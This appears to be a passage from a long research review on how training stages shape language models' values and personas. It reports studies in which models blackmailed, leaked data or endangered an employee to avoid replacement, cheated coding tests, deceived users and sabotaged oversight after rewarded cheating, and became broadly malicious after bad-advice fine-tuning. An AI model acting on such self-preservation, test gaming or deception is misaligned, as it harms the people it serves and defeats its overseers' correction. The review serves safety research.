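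A reader of the AI Futures Project's essay objected that a model may fall back on characters from pretraining when a situation is unlike anything in post-training. Some evidence supports this. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which ordinary alignment training made a misbehaving model act safely in chat-like conversations, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. The paper also mentions the worry that the problem could become far worse once models think of themselves as superhuman AI, because most writing about superhuman AI is so negative.

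The AI Futures Project has better support for its argument that one more story hardly matters, because the effects in *Alignment Pretraining* came from about 2,800 documents for every question. The project adds in its essay that if text on that scale does shape models, developers can filter their data or supply a million stories about AI systems that behave well.

### Whether models spring back

A different argument for the importance of pretraining is that models tend to return to it. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, compare a model to springs joined end to end, with one spring for each dataset it has learned from. When further training pulls on the model, the larger datasets act as the stiffer springs and stretch less. For two datasets, the relationship is roughly

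|D₁| × Δ₁ = |D₂| × Δ₂

where |D| is the size of a dataset and Δ is how far the model moves away from it. If the pretraining data is 100 times as large as the post-training data, a little further training should disturb what the model learned in post-training 100 times as much. The derivation rests on assumptions about how the data is distributed that the researchers haven't checked.

In one experiment, researchers saved copies of a model at three points during fine-tuning. They then trained earlier copies on replies from later ones, and vice versa. The loss was always lower when a later copy trained on an earlier copy's replies, though in one case only slightly (0.1719 versus 0.1721). This may mean that models return to an earlier state more easily than they move to a later one, or only that the earlier copies wrote more predictable replies.

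In another experiment, models were trained on up to 10,000 safe replies and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training started out safer, but became unsafe faster and ended up worse. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining. Unsafe replies would make almost any model less safe, so the evidence that these models were returning to their pretrained behavior is how quickly they changed.

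Tice and colleagues looked for the same effect with harmless training by fine-tuning their finished models on 1.86 million conversations of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. The models mostly stayed where post-training had left them. The model with bad examples throughout is the most informative case, because it had fallen from 51 percent to 27 and had plenty of room to rise again.

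Good pretraining did not protect models from harmful fine-tuning. All four main versions became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports advice. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes a related experiment in a small artificial setting, where researchers could control exactly how much of the pretraining data was misaligned. A larger share of misaligned data made a fault from later fine-tuning spread more widely for tasks that were hard to learn, but made little difference for easy ones.

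### What the later training is about

Python exercises may have been an easy test. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started with a Llama 3.1 8B model midtrained on 3,000 synthetic texts about compassion for animals. They fine-tuned one copy on 5,000 examples of general helpfulness, such as summarizing and brainstorming, and another on 5,000 coding examples. Another model then graded the copies' answers to 30 English questions involving animals.

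The midtrained model scored 60.2 percent. The helpfulness examples didn't argue against compassion, but training on them lowered the score to 35.7 percent. After the coding training, the score was 65.2 percent, a rise small enough to be due to chance. The copy trained on helpfulness also did worse than the coding copy on questions in other languages, although all the examples were in English.

Coding training seems to have lowered the score when it was done with reinforcement learning, though less than helpfulness training did. On a larger set of 114 questions in several languages, the model scored 30.3 percent after reinforcement learning on coding and 15.4 percent after reinforcement learning for helpfulness. The midtrained model's results on the English and non-English questions average about 44 percent.

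Seawell and colleagues think that helpfulness training does more damage because it uses some of the same internal representations as compassion. Another possibility is that the model learned to answer only what the user asked. Someone who wants a recipe for lobster hasn't asked about the lobster's interests, and a model could stop mentioning them without changing how it weighs them. The helpfulness copy's scores for general moral reasoning in English also dropped, from 58.0 to 46.4 percent, which suggests that the way it answered moral questions of all kinds changed. Every copy started from the same midtrained model, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the original 60.2 percent was due to the midtraining.

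Even so, nearly every base model goes through chat training next. If Tice and colleagues had used ordinary conversations instead of Python, they would have had a harder test of whether the effect of the good examples lasts.

### A persona from the first token

One response is to add comments from the Assistant to the pretraining data. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short first-person comments into about 10 percent of documents from the start of pretraining, each after a special marker for the Assistant. Partway through a thread about winding back odometers, for instance, the Assistant might comment that this cheats buyers of information they need. Another model wrote the comments, which averaged 53 tokens, following a constitution of 35 articles on topics such as honesty and harm.

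The main models had 3 billion parameters and were trained on 500 billion tokens. One was trained on the comments throughout pretraining, another on the same comments only at the end, and another on none. All were then trained on the same 300,000 conversations, in which the Assistant replied in the voice of the comments.

On a multiple-choice test of the constitution, the model with comments throughout scored 66.7 percent and the model with none scored 55.2 percent. The model with comments throughout also chose the risky option 18 percentage points less often in moral dilemmas that the training hadn't targeted. Adding the comments only at the end didn't produce this improvement in the dilemmas, but it was enough to make models resist attempts to trick them into harmful answers.

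Almost none of this was visible before post-training, when the same two models were about 3 points apart on both tests. When the researchers used ordinary replies in post-training, most of the advantage in the dilemmas never appeared. Reading the comments had barely changed the model's choices, but it had changed what the model could learn from the right conversations later. To check that something carried over, the researchers removed every conversation that cited a particular article of the constitution and measured how often the models still cited it, which isn't the same as obeying it. The model that had read the comments cited the missing article 21 percent as often as usual, while the model that hadn't read them never did.

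The researchers also trained a smaller model on comments in the third person. It did about as well on the constitution test as a model trained without comments. This is the most direct evidence so far that a moral judgment has more effect in pretraining when it comes in the Assistant's own voice, but it is weak evidence because post-training used the first person and so suited the first-person comments better. The effect at this size was also modest. The small model scored 37 percent with first-person comments and 26 percent with none, and guessing would score 25 percent.

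In another variation, the small model learned to write the comments but not to predict the harmful documents around them, and most of the benefit on the constitution test disappeared. This result fits the puzzle about bad examples. A model may need to learn what cheating looks like before it can learn much from a remark against cheating.

Good examples worked well when Tice and colleagues added them late in training, but the comments used by Minder and colleagues did not. The tests may explain the difference. The synthetic documents described AI systems in situations much like the test questions, whereas the comments were about ordinary web pages and the test dilemmas were about other subjects. A model might need earlier training to apply a norm to unfamiliar choices, even if late training is enough for familiar ones. Minder and colleagues also found that the advantage of early comments in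 the dilemmas grew from about 4 points in the smaller model to 19 in the larger.

That advantage persisted after further training on chemistry lessons, although every model got worse. Nobody has tested whether it persists after reinforcement learning, for which some developers already use about as much computing power as for pretraining.

### Other assistants' transcripts

People post their conversations with chatbots online, so newer models are trained on many transcripts of older assistants. If a model learns about itself from others like it, these transcripts should be among the most influential texts in its data. No controlled study appears to have measured their effect. The keyword filter in *Alignment Pretraining* removed them together with everything else about AI, so its results don't show whether transcripts affect a model differently from other text about AI, such as film reviews.

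The closest work uses invented transcripts. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) turned harmful web pages into dialogues in which a user makes a dangerous request and an assistant politely refuses and explains why. It often replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or occupations, such as a student and a teacher, but for variety, not to compare the effects. Minder and colleagues found that SafeLM, the model from this project, refused 33 percent of harmless requests, about twice the rate of their own models. SafeLM's training also included filtered and rewritten web pages, so the dialogues may not be the cause.

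A proper test would pretrain one model on data that includes real transcripts of conversations with AI assistants, and another on the same data with the speakers in those transcripts relabeled as, say, a librarian and a visitor. Both models would then go through the same post-training. Some of the transcripts should show an assistant lying or flattering the user, because a model that had read only good ones could look honest just by copying their usual tone.

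## Training on the model's own replies, with and without prior reading

Supervised fine-tuning falls between watching a conversation and taking part in one. The model is trained on replies in its own turn, but someone else usually wrote them, and what the model would have said instead has no consequences.

Only reinforcement learning, the nearest counterpart of enactive learning, makes the outcome depend on the model's own words. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes training that uses both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The researchers gave gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, a constitution (a written account of how an AI should behave) and had it answer questions the rules applied to. They then fine-tuned the model on the answers that followed the rules, leaving the constitution out of the prompt. In a later stage, the model wrote its own answers, and a judge scored them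 against the constitution.

Scored practice has changed the behavior of several models surprisingly little, while training a model to recite a few thousand replies can change how it behaves in almost every situation. If models resembled the children in White's experiment, who gave little after only watching, scored practice should cause most of the change.

### From insecure code to general malice

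In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, answered with code containing security flaws. Afterwards GPT-4o gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. This was the original example of emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and found that bad advice produces it more strongly than bad code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of several fields, such as health, law and car maintenance, with correct and incorrect answers. After training on incorrect car advice, GPT-4o responded to a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting, among other things, robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Training on correct answers had no such effect. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously absurd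 advice.

A disposition that a model picks up from its own replies in one narrow field can spread well beyond that field, but it isn't necessarily durable. Fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples was enough to suppress the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. Human-written data was also much less potent than model-written data. It made models broadly misaligned only when they had become slightly incoherent or had been slightly misaligned to begin with. This fits what Vetter and colleagues found with web pages about villains.

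A model told to give wrong answers had written the incorrect advice, and the wording might have carried hints of ill will. To rule this out, Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote its own answers, and a grader rewarded inaccurate ones. The model received only a number for each answer, with no text to imitate, and it still became misaligned in many of the fields they tried. In its written reasoning, the original o3-mini often mentioned that it was answering as ChatGPT, while the retrained models sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona instead.

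Wang and colleagues also tested versions of both models that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. After supervised fine-tuning, these versions were about as misaligned as the ordinary ones, but after reinforcement learning they were considerably more misaligned. Wang and colleagues suspect that a model's starting behavior matters more when it learns from its own outputs. That makes sense, since a score can only strengthen a reply that the model writes, whereas fine-tuning can teach it a reply that it would never have written. Earlier training in good behavior may therefore give a model some protection against bad rewards that it doesn't give against fine-tuning on bad replies.

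Rewarding a model for cheating is a more realistic danger than rewarding it for bad medical advice, because developers do it by accident. A coding model can earn a high score by writing a program that passes the tests without solving the problem. When Wang and colleagues studied cheating on real coding tasks, the model didn't become broadly misaligned, but it deceived people more and sabotaged oversight more often. MacDiarmid and colleagues found a wider effect in November 2025, and *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* cites their work as a case in which rewarded cheating led to misalignment across unrelated tasks. Later alignment training made their model behave in chats but not when it worked as an agent, so the correction was narrower than the misalignment.

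The two results may differ because the models interpreted cheating differently. Someone who uses a loophole in a badly written test could be committing fraud or doing what the examiner obviously allows. Experiments on instructions given during training suggest that such interpretations matter a great deal.

### Asking for the bad behavior

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to short math problems, all in Spanish and all in capital letters. The model then answered other questions in Spanish and in capitals. The researchers repeated the training with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" added to every example. When they tested this model without the instruction, it answered in English but still often used capitals. When they trained with an instruction to use capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish but not in capitals.

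Tan and colleagues used the same method to reduce malice, putting "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the training examples of insecure code. The model still learned to write insecure code, but its answers to other questions were malicious far less often than after training without the instruction. Emergent misalignment had also appeared after training on a dataset in which the assistant claimed to like things such as out-of-tune recorder solos. The same instruction reduced it there too, although the dataset contained nothing malicious.

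Tan and colleagues think the instruction works by making the replies less surprising. If a model gives a Spanish reply to an English question a probability of 1 in 100, the loss is 4.6, and training has to change the model a lot. If an instruction to speak Spanish raises the probability to 9 in 10, the loss is only 0.1, and the model needs to change very little. In support of this explanation, they found that a nearly identical instruction that didn't mention errors in the code gave no protection. They also taught a model that a character called Alice writes in capitals and one called Bob writes in Spanish. When they trained on the same replies with an instruction that relied on such an association, the instruction worked as an inoculation only if the model had already learned the association.

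Under the persona accounts, the explanation would instead be that a reply made on request gives little evidence about the character who makes it. The two explanations have mostly the same practical implications.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), a separate paper with the same main title, tested the method on forum conversations. On Reddit's Change My View, people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. The researchers selected 24,000 exchanges in which the reply was both persuasive and abusive, then trained a base model, Qwen2-7B, to produce those replies in its own turn. When the training prompt included an instruction such as "Write a very mean and disrespectful response", the model was less abusive afterwards than one trained without the instruction and given a safety instruction during testing instead. Four of the five instructions they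 tried had this effect, and the stronger ones worked better.

On a real forum, people usually condemn an insult after somebody has made it. A model that predicts text from left to right must predict the insult before it reads the rebuke, so the rebuke can't lower the loss on the insult. If surprise drives the change in the model, a later rebuke can't inoculate it the way a warning at the top of the thread could, though it may still teach the model that people disapprove.

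The method is fragile, since its effect can depend on a single word. In another of their experiments, Wichers and colleagues wanted to stop a model from agreeing with users' wrong answers. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well as an inoculation, but "Respond as if the above solution is correct" worked much worse. Inoculation also leaves the model able to behave badly when a prompt calls for it. Tan and colleagues could still bring out broad malice with the instruction "You write insecure code", which neither asks for malice nor appeared in training. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) likewise found that unwanted behavior stays available on request, although the researchers could largely restrict it to prompts that included a password.

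The same effect should apply to good conduct, where it is unwanted. If a model is trained on honest replies only under the instruction "You are an honest assistant", the instruction can account for the honesty, and the training may do less to make honesty part of the model's character. Developers can avoid this by removing the instruction before training, as Kutasov and colleagues did in *Teaching Claude Why*. They also tried the reverse of inoculation, placing an instruction to "stop at nothing" before well-behaved replies, and report that misconduct fell further.

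### The stage that sets a model's opinions

Post-training can also unintentionally change what a model says about moral and political questions. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked four base models 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion, at intervals during post-training. GPT-4o classified the answers as supportive, opposed or neutral.

Supervised fine-tuning had the largest effect, and it came early. Bhatia and colleagues used two popular datasets made to teach models to follow instructions. One, WildChat, consists of real conversations between people and an older OpenAI model, GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides. After training on it, a small Llama model gave neutral answers about immigration 38 percentage points more often, and the share of neutral answers was close to its peak after 9 percent of the training. Training on the other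 dataset, Alpaca, which consists of tasks and answers written by a model, barely changed the share of neutral answers and raised support for immigration by 15 points.

The models adopted the outlook of their fine-tuning examples, which is roughly what one would expect given the fine-tuning loss. About 72 percent of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral, and 67 percent of those in Alpaca were supportive.

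Preference training mostly left these opinions alone. Bhatia and colleagues call the changes minimal, which is a little generous, because one method raised support on climate change by 27 points. They trace the general stability to the data. The better and worse replies in common preference datasets usually take the same position and differ in tone or length. The loss for direct preference optimization shows why such pairs teach a model so little about opinions:

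L = −log σ(β [log p(w)/p₀(w) − log p(l)/p₀(l)])

Here w is the better reply, l is the worse one, p₀ is the probability before preference training, β is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If both replies are neutral and training makes neutral replies twice as likely, both ratios double. The two logarithms grow by the same amount, so their difference stays the same and the model is not rewarded for becoming more neutral.

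To test the effect of real disagreement, the researchers built 9,453 pairs in which one reply supported a position and the other opposed it. Direct preference optimization now raised support for immigration by 53 points when the supportive reply was preferred. When the opposing reply was preferred, the model moved only part of the way, because fine-tuning had left it with few opposing answers to reinforce. Proximal policy optimization, a form of reinforcement learning and the method closest to learning by doing, had the least influence on opinions, hardly changing the model in either direction. This was largely because it penalizes drift away from the fine-tuned model. Developers choose the strength of that penalty, and weakening it allowed more change.

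*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* found a similar pattern in Olmo 3 7B with a much larger test of 43,960 questions, each setting two values against each other. The ranking of the model's values changed most during chat fine-tuning and preference training, and very little during reinforcement learning. But preference training had a larger effect than Bhatia and colleagues' results would suggest, and it partly reversed the caution the model had learned in fine-tuning, possibly because Olmo's preference data contained more pairs that differed in whether the assistant complied. Reinforcement learning rewarded only answers that a program could check, so it had little bearing on values.

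Both studies measure what a model says when asked. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* also reports tests of conduct, including cheating on programming tasks. The researchers gave the base versions of two Gemini models only the usual supervised fine-tuning. On most safety measures, the resulting models came out very close to the released versions, which had been through every stage of training. The researchers don't claim that this holds for other companies' models.

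Scripted replies can also pass on tendencies that they don't visibly show. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail?* reports an experiment in which researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash on the same 10,000 prompts with replies from different models. The trained model was prone to blackmail in a contrived test when the replies came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when they came from Olmo's own training data. The researchers narrowed the cause down to 540 prompts that involved role-play. Swapping in the Olmo replies on those prompts stopped the blackmail. Deleting the prompts barely reduced it, so the remaining replies must have been enough to bring the tendency back, though nobody knows yet what it was about them. In this case, the model seems to have learned something about the model whose replies it was trained to repeat, which is closer to observing a teacher than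 to acting for itself.

### One set of replies and two lessons

All these models learned from the replies themselves. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested whether earlier reading can change what a model learns from replies. They wrote two model specs, which are developers' descriptions of how their models should behave, about cheese. In both, the model prefers cheeses such as cream cheese to ones such as Brie, but the reason is affordability in one and a fondness for American culture in the other.

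One base model was trained on synthetic documents about the first spec, and another on documents about the second. Both then went through the same fine-tuning on conversations in which the assistant stated its taste in cheese. Afterwards, the first model preferred more affordable options in art, fashion and transportation, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents but not the cheese conversations generalized less well.

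In Grusec and Redler's experiment, eight-year-olds' later generosity likewise depended on how an adult had explained a gift they had already made. The models got their explanation beforehand, but in both experiments the same behavior led to different habits depending on the reason given for it.

According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, the documents had to explicitly present the behavior as a consequence of the value, at least in this setting, because mentioning the two together wasn't enough. *Alignment midtraining for animals* instead used documents that never said anyone should care about animals and merely associated concern for them with good results. That also raised a model's scores, so association may be enough to teach a general attitude even when it doesn't establish which of two values explains a particular habit.

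Li and colleagues then ran a higher-stakes test, in which a model works as a company's email agent and reads in the messages that it may soon be replaced. It can protect itself by leaking company data or putting an employee in danger. The spec for this experiment described how a wish to survive can distort judgment, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning data consisted of short conversations without emails or tools. The table shows the percentage of harmful actions.

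| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor replies | 68 | 54 |
| Replies with written reasoning, no documents | 48 | 14 |
| Documents, then replies | 5 | 7 |

Li and colleagues report that reading the documents and then training on example replies worked far better than either step alone. The difference was very large for Qwen2.5. For Qwen3, training on replies with reasoning removed most of the problem by itself, and with more of these replies the model did about as well without the documents. Reading may only have reduced the number of replies Qwen3 needed. Models that read the documents first needed 10 to 60 times fewer example replies to reach a similar result.

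This is good evidence on two of the tests for holding a norm. The behavior carried over from short chats to long agent tasks, and it persisted when it meant accepting replacement. However, the spec was about self-preservation, a topic already familiar to the models.

It is also unclear whether the models accepted the spec or only worked out what their developers wanted to see, since either could produce a low rate of harmful actions. In an online discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining*, one reader argued that a model should learn its spec before it has any notion of itself. Otherwise it might conclude that its developers want it to display certain traits and that it should "play along for now". One of the researchers answered that their standard method starts from a base model. But they had used models with earlier chat training for the email tests, so the reader's worry applies to their most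 important result.

The researchers also compared three specs built on the same five rules. One only stated the rules, one explained the reasons for them, and one added many detailed subrules. Both the explanations and the subrules made harmful actions less common. With bare rules, models sometimes used a rule as an excuse, for instance by arguing that their own deletion was an irreversible act of the kind the rules forbade. This resembles what Bandura called moral disengagement. For Qwen2.5, such arguments appeared in 20 percent of cases with bare rules, 12 percent with subrules and 2 percent with explanations.

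### Good conduct with and without reasons

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic took up the same subject after Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 percent of trials across three tests that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage a rival's research or frame a person for a crime. They now think the main cause was a gap in the model's safety training, though they also considered whether training had accidentally rewarded such conduct. Nearly all of the safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, so when the model worked as an agent with tools, it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about AI systems in dramatic stories.

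To demonstrate the right behavior, the researchers generated tens of thousands of scenarios that tempted the model to misbehave, then fine-tuned it on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant didn't give in. Misconduct fell only from 22 to 15 percent, although the training examples closely resembled the tests.

Next they sampled new replies with instructions that encouraged the assistant to think about its values, then removed the instructions before training. The assistant now explained why giving in to the temptation would be wrong, whereas in the earlier transcripts it had often just ignored the temptation and carried on with its work. The misconduct rate dropped to about 3 percent, and to about 1 percent with nearly three times as much data. The assistant did the right thing in both sets of transcripts, so the demonstrated action can't explain the difference.

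The most efficient data consisted of conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and asks for advice, with no temptation for the assistant itself. In one, a user responsible for the security of a regional power grid wants to let automated defenses act more often without human approval, because attackers are exploiting the delay. The assistant takes the problem seriously, asks what went wrong when an automated response once cut off 47,000 customers, and says that a wider group of people should make the decision. Three million tokens of such advice improved the model as much as the 85 million tokens of temptations. Training on the advice also produced the best results on a broader assessment of the model's behavior, where training on the temptations had helped much less.

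The advice was effective because another copy of Claude had rewritten each reply before training to fit Anthropic's constitution more closely. Without that step, the same format left misconduct at 19 percent, hardly better than with no advice training. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that reasons matter more than actions. But the rewriting probably improved the replies in other ways too, including tact and attention to detail, so the experiment doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of the reasons. Li and colleagues' results with three specs support the same conclusion with better controls.

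### Documents, stories and the name Claude

Kutasov and colleagues also started with reading, training base models on synthetic documents about the constitution and fictional stories in which an AI behaves admirably, and then on a general set of chats. The blackmail rate in a test fell from 65 to 19 percent. Few of the stories resembled the test, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations. Some described the character's inner life, including how it set boundaries or dealt with self-criticism. The researchers aren't sure whether describing the character's inner life was necessary or whether any stories about kind AI systems would have worked.

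Models learned the constitution less accurately from conversations in which the assistant described its own values than from the documents those conversations were based on. The researchers suggest, plausibly, that models acquire most of their knowledge from documents and learn from chats mainly how to use it. A model trained to state an unfamiliar fact about itself may learn the fact, or may learn that the Assistant makes things up. Documents had a smaller advantage on open-ended questions about values, which come closer to testing how a model behaves.

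Models with better knowledge of the constitution also blackmailed less, which the researchers take as a sign that they had absorbed it to some extent. But these models had generally read more documents, and reading more could have separately improved their knowledge and reduced blackmail. In Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, early versions of Gemini 3 Flash that had read about Gemini's supposed traits could list them when asked for important values, but didn't reliably show them in conversation. After many weeks, the team got documents to improve behavior on most of the tests, while fine-tuning on example replies improved it on all of them.

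Training on those replies had side effects. In one early attempt, the team wrote examples in which the model asked for clarification when a request was vague. Each example was reasonable on its own, but the model learned to ask for clarification constantly, even when the question was "What is 1+1?"

A norm can hold unevenly within one model. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. The scenario didn't ask for a villain. Even if the model was playing a part, which could limit what the test shows about its own norms, changing the name was enough to weaken the norm. Similarly, identification in Kelman's theory depends on the relationship being on a person's mind.

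Kutasov and colleagues also found that models answered questions about their values differently when asked "what does Claude think" than when asked "what do you think". The difference remained after fine-tuning on high-quality replies in the Assistant's voice, and even Claude Opus 4.5 showed it. The researchers infer that the model isn't fully attached to the Claude character. A person who answered "what does a good nurse think?" and "what do you think?" differently would have learned the profession's norms without quite adopting them. But the comparison only concerns what models say, and a model could describe itself badly and still behave well.

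### What later training keeps

Some of these effects survive reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a small Claude model, one with ordinary fine-tuning and three that had also read documents about the constitution, and gave all four reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. The versions that had read the documents started ahead and stayed ahead, and the training improved them further. This was an easy test, since the rewards favored the same conduct as the documents. According to The Decoder, Li and colleagues didn't test their method against reinforcement learning.

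Results elsewhere are mixed. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reviews one study in which the benefits lasted through reinforcement learning and another in which they tended to disappear when models learned to reason at length. A third study found weaker benefits when a model had to resist active pressure.

*Alignment midtraining for animals* compared training on documents with training on example replies, and the documents seemed to work better. A model trained on about 3,000 documents scored 77 percent on a test of compassion for animals, compared with 40 percent for one trained on questions with compassionate answers. But the documents contained 5.12 million tokens to learn, and the answers only about 190,000, because the loss excluded the users' questions. The documents' advantage disappeared after further training on 5,000 unrelated instruction-following examples.

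### Watching, reciting and doing

Pretraining is like watching, and fine-tuning like doing, in some ways. Gemini learned about traits early on without showing them, which looks like Bandura's acquisition without performance, and practice helped close the gap. Li and colleagues' models needed training on both the documents and the replies to get the full benefit.

Psychologists' division between observation and action has no obvious place for the advice that worked so well. In giving it, the model spoke in its own turn, but about someone else's dilemma and with nothing to gain or lose, as people do when they discuss a friend's troubles. The closest thing to rehearsing good conduct was the set of transcripts in which the assistant silently passed up a temptation, and it helped much less than the transcripts in which the assistant gave its reasons. Grusec and Goodnow's account fits these results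 better than the division between observation and action because it focuses on whether a child understands the message and then accepts it, however the message arrives.

How the reply was produced also matters. Supervised fine-tuning made models resemble whoever wrote their scripts, in opinions and apparently in vices, and an instruction at the top of the script could determine which traits they kept. This is observational learning in Bandura's sense, except that the learner has to produce the other person's words itself. A document can present the same reasons without requiring the learner to state them as its own. No experiment has yet given one model a set of reasons as documents and another the same reasons as its own replies, with equal amounts of text and the same tests of conduct. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from the reasons and how much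 from stating them.

A model fully learns by doing only in reinforcement learning, where what gets rewarded seems to matter more than having acted. Rewarding Olmo for correct sums barely changed its values, while rewarding o3-mini for bad advice gave it a different character, even though it had no example to copy. A model could therefore read a constitution, recite thoughtful advice and then learn from a badly designed coding exercise that cheating is rewarded. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to prevent this.

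## What changes inside the network

A model that holds a norm and one that only performs it may give similar answers, so researchers also look for differences in the activations, the numbers the network computes as it runs. Wu and colleagues did this for beliefs about oneself. How much these measurements reveal about a norm depends on the tool used.

### Probes, steering vectors and sparse features

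A linear probe is a scoring rule for activations. To build one for truth, researchers feed a model many true and false sentences and record the activations x at the end of each. They then look for weights w and a constant b that make

score = w · x + b

high for the true sentences and low for the false ones. If the rule also works on new sentences, the activations contain information that separates true from false, though the model may not use it. A probe for moral disapproval would probably work on any model that predicts forum threads well, because foreseeing a rebuke requires recognizing what provokes it. A successful probe is therefore good evidence that a model knows a norm, but weak evidence that it holds one.

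A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations while it writes. If adding the vector makes the model lie, then that change in activations is enough to cause lying. Researchers can't establish this with a probe. But a strong steering vector can produce behavior that the model would never show without it.

Sparse features come from a second network, which learns to reconstruct the activations by combining a few directions from a very large set. Researchers work out what each feature represents by reading the texts that activate it. They don't have to decide beforehand what to look for, but the labels are their own interpretations. If the same feature is active when a model reads about a swindler and when it deceives a user, the model represents the two kinds of deceit in partly the same way. Researchers still have to test the model's behavior to learn whether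 it deceives users by default.

### Playing Darwin and believing him

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) uses truth probes to test whether models represent a character's claims as true while playing that character. The characters are historical figures, because historians know roughly what they got wrong. Darwin, for example, would have agreed that an invisible aether carries light, but not that the Sun orbits the Earth. Both claims are false, so a difference in how the model represents them should come from the role.

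The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B play ten historical figures and five general types from the past. They set up these characters with prompts, lists of biographical facts, fine-tuning on 300 in-character replies, and a longer procedure called Open Character Training. In that procedure, a model learns to prefer in-character replies to its usual ones, then trains on descriptions of itself as the character. For comparison, the researchers made other models emergently misaligned by fine-tuning them on bad advice.

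The researchers scaled the probe so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. They wrote false claims into the model's side of a conversation, objected that many experts disagreed, and recorded whether the model stood by the claims. They also asked it questions whose answers depended on those claims.

| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Shift toward "true" | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
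|---|---|---|---|
| 300 replies in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Bad advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

In the last row, the shift is for claims that deny or excuse historical atrocities, which shifted most, while the percentages cover false claims on all 13 topics.

Sturgeon and colleagues report that models fine-tuned on 300 replies to play characters such as Darwin stayed in character in 98 percent of their answers about who they were. But when challenged about the aether, the model playing Darwin said it was "no physicist" and withdrew its claim. A misaligned model, challenged in the same way, repeated that Pol Pot's evacuation of Cambodia's cities had been a reasonable decision. The misaligned Llama was not stubborn in general, because it stood by ordinary true statements only 35 percent of the time.

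This is the closest yet to a test, using a model's internal representations, of whether it holds a view or only performs it. The role-playing models said things they still represented as false, while training on bad advice changed what the model represented as true. But the shift of 0.28 was much smaller than the distance from false to true. The two groups were also tested on different claims. Whether an aether exists is a settled question in physics, whereas calling an evacuation "reasonable" is partly a value judgment, and a model's judgments of such claims may be easier to change. The researchers showed that the amount of training didn't explain the difference between the groups, but the content of the claims might explain part of it.

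A truth probe also measures what a model represents as true, which is different from the norms it has adopted. A swindler who rolls back an odometer knows what it should read, and a model could likewise represent "lying harms buyers" as true and still lie to them.

### When the probe's reading flips

Role-play sometimes changes these representations. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a direction for "factuality" in Gemma 3 27B, a Google model. They then had the model process scripted conversations as though it had taken part in them. In one script, an AI discusses its own consciousness. In another, an AI explains the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god.

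Factuality scores for answers to general science questions hardly changed, but on questions about the conversation's topic, false answers came to score as more factual than true ones. When two copies of a model argued over whether they were conscious, the scores swung back and forth as the speaker changed. A direction for "ethics" also reversed after a user said it was opposite day.

The two experiments used different models, probes and topics, so it isn't clear why the probe readings barely moved for Darwin's physics but did move for the chakras. But a single reading evidently isn't enough to distinguish a lasting change from a role that will end with the conversation. This is less of a problem for the misaligned models, because training had changed their parameters and they needed no prompt to adopt a role.

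Stories had much less effect than conversations. Gemma's scores barely changed after it had apparently written a story about a civilization inside the sun. They changed somewhat more after a story about a language model with Gemma's own name becoming conscious, but still much less than after the scripts. The model seems to have adapted more to a position it had apparently taken than to one it had described. These stories were only in the model's context, and the work on story imprinting shows that training on thousands of stories can change a model.

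### Directions learned from Alex

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that a model does not represent other people's conduct separately from its own. If it did, a norm learned from their conversations would have no obvious way to affect the Assistant. The researchers took copies of OLMo-3-7B saved at 17 points in pretraining and gave each copy a description of someone called Alex, who means to cause harm in one version and is harmless in the other. Each copy then continued texts about what Alex would do in situations such as finding a neighbor's wallet. Subtracting the average activations for the harmless Alex from those for the harmful one gave a direction for evil. The same method gave directions for flattery, rudeness and humor.

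Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22 percent of pretraining, though the one for humor was still weak at the end. They may have existed earlier, since the method only works on a model that can write coherently. The earliest directions differed considerably from the final ones, with a cosine similarity of about 0.3, where 1 would mean identical. Yet adding these early directions, which were found in third-person text about Alex, to the finished chat model still made the Assistant's replies more evil, flattering or rude.

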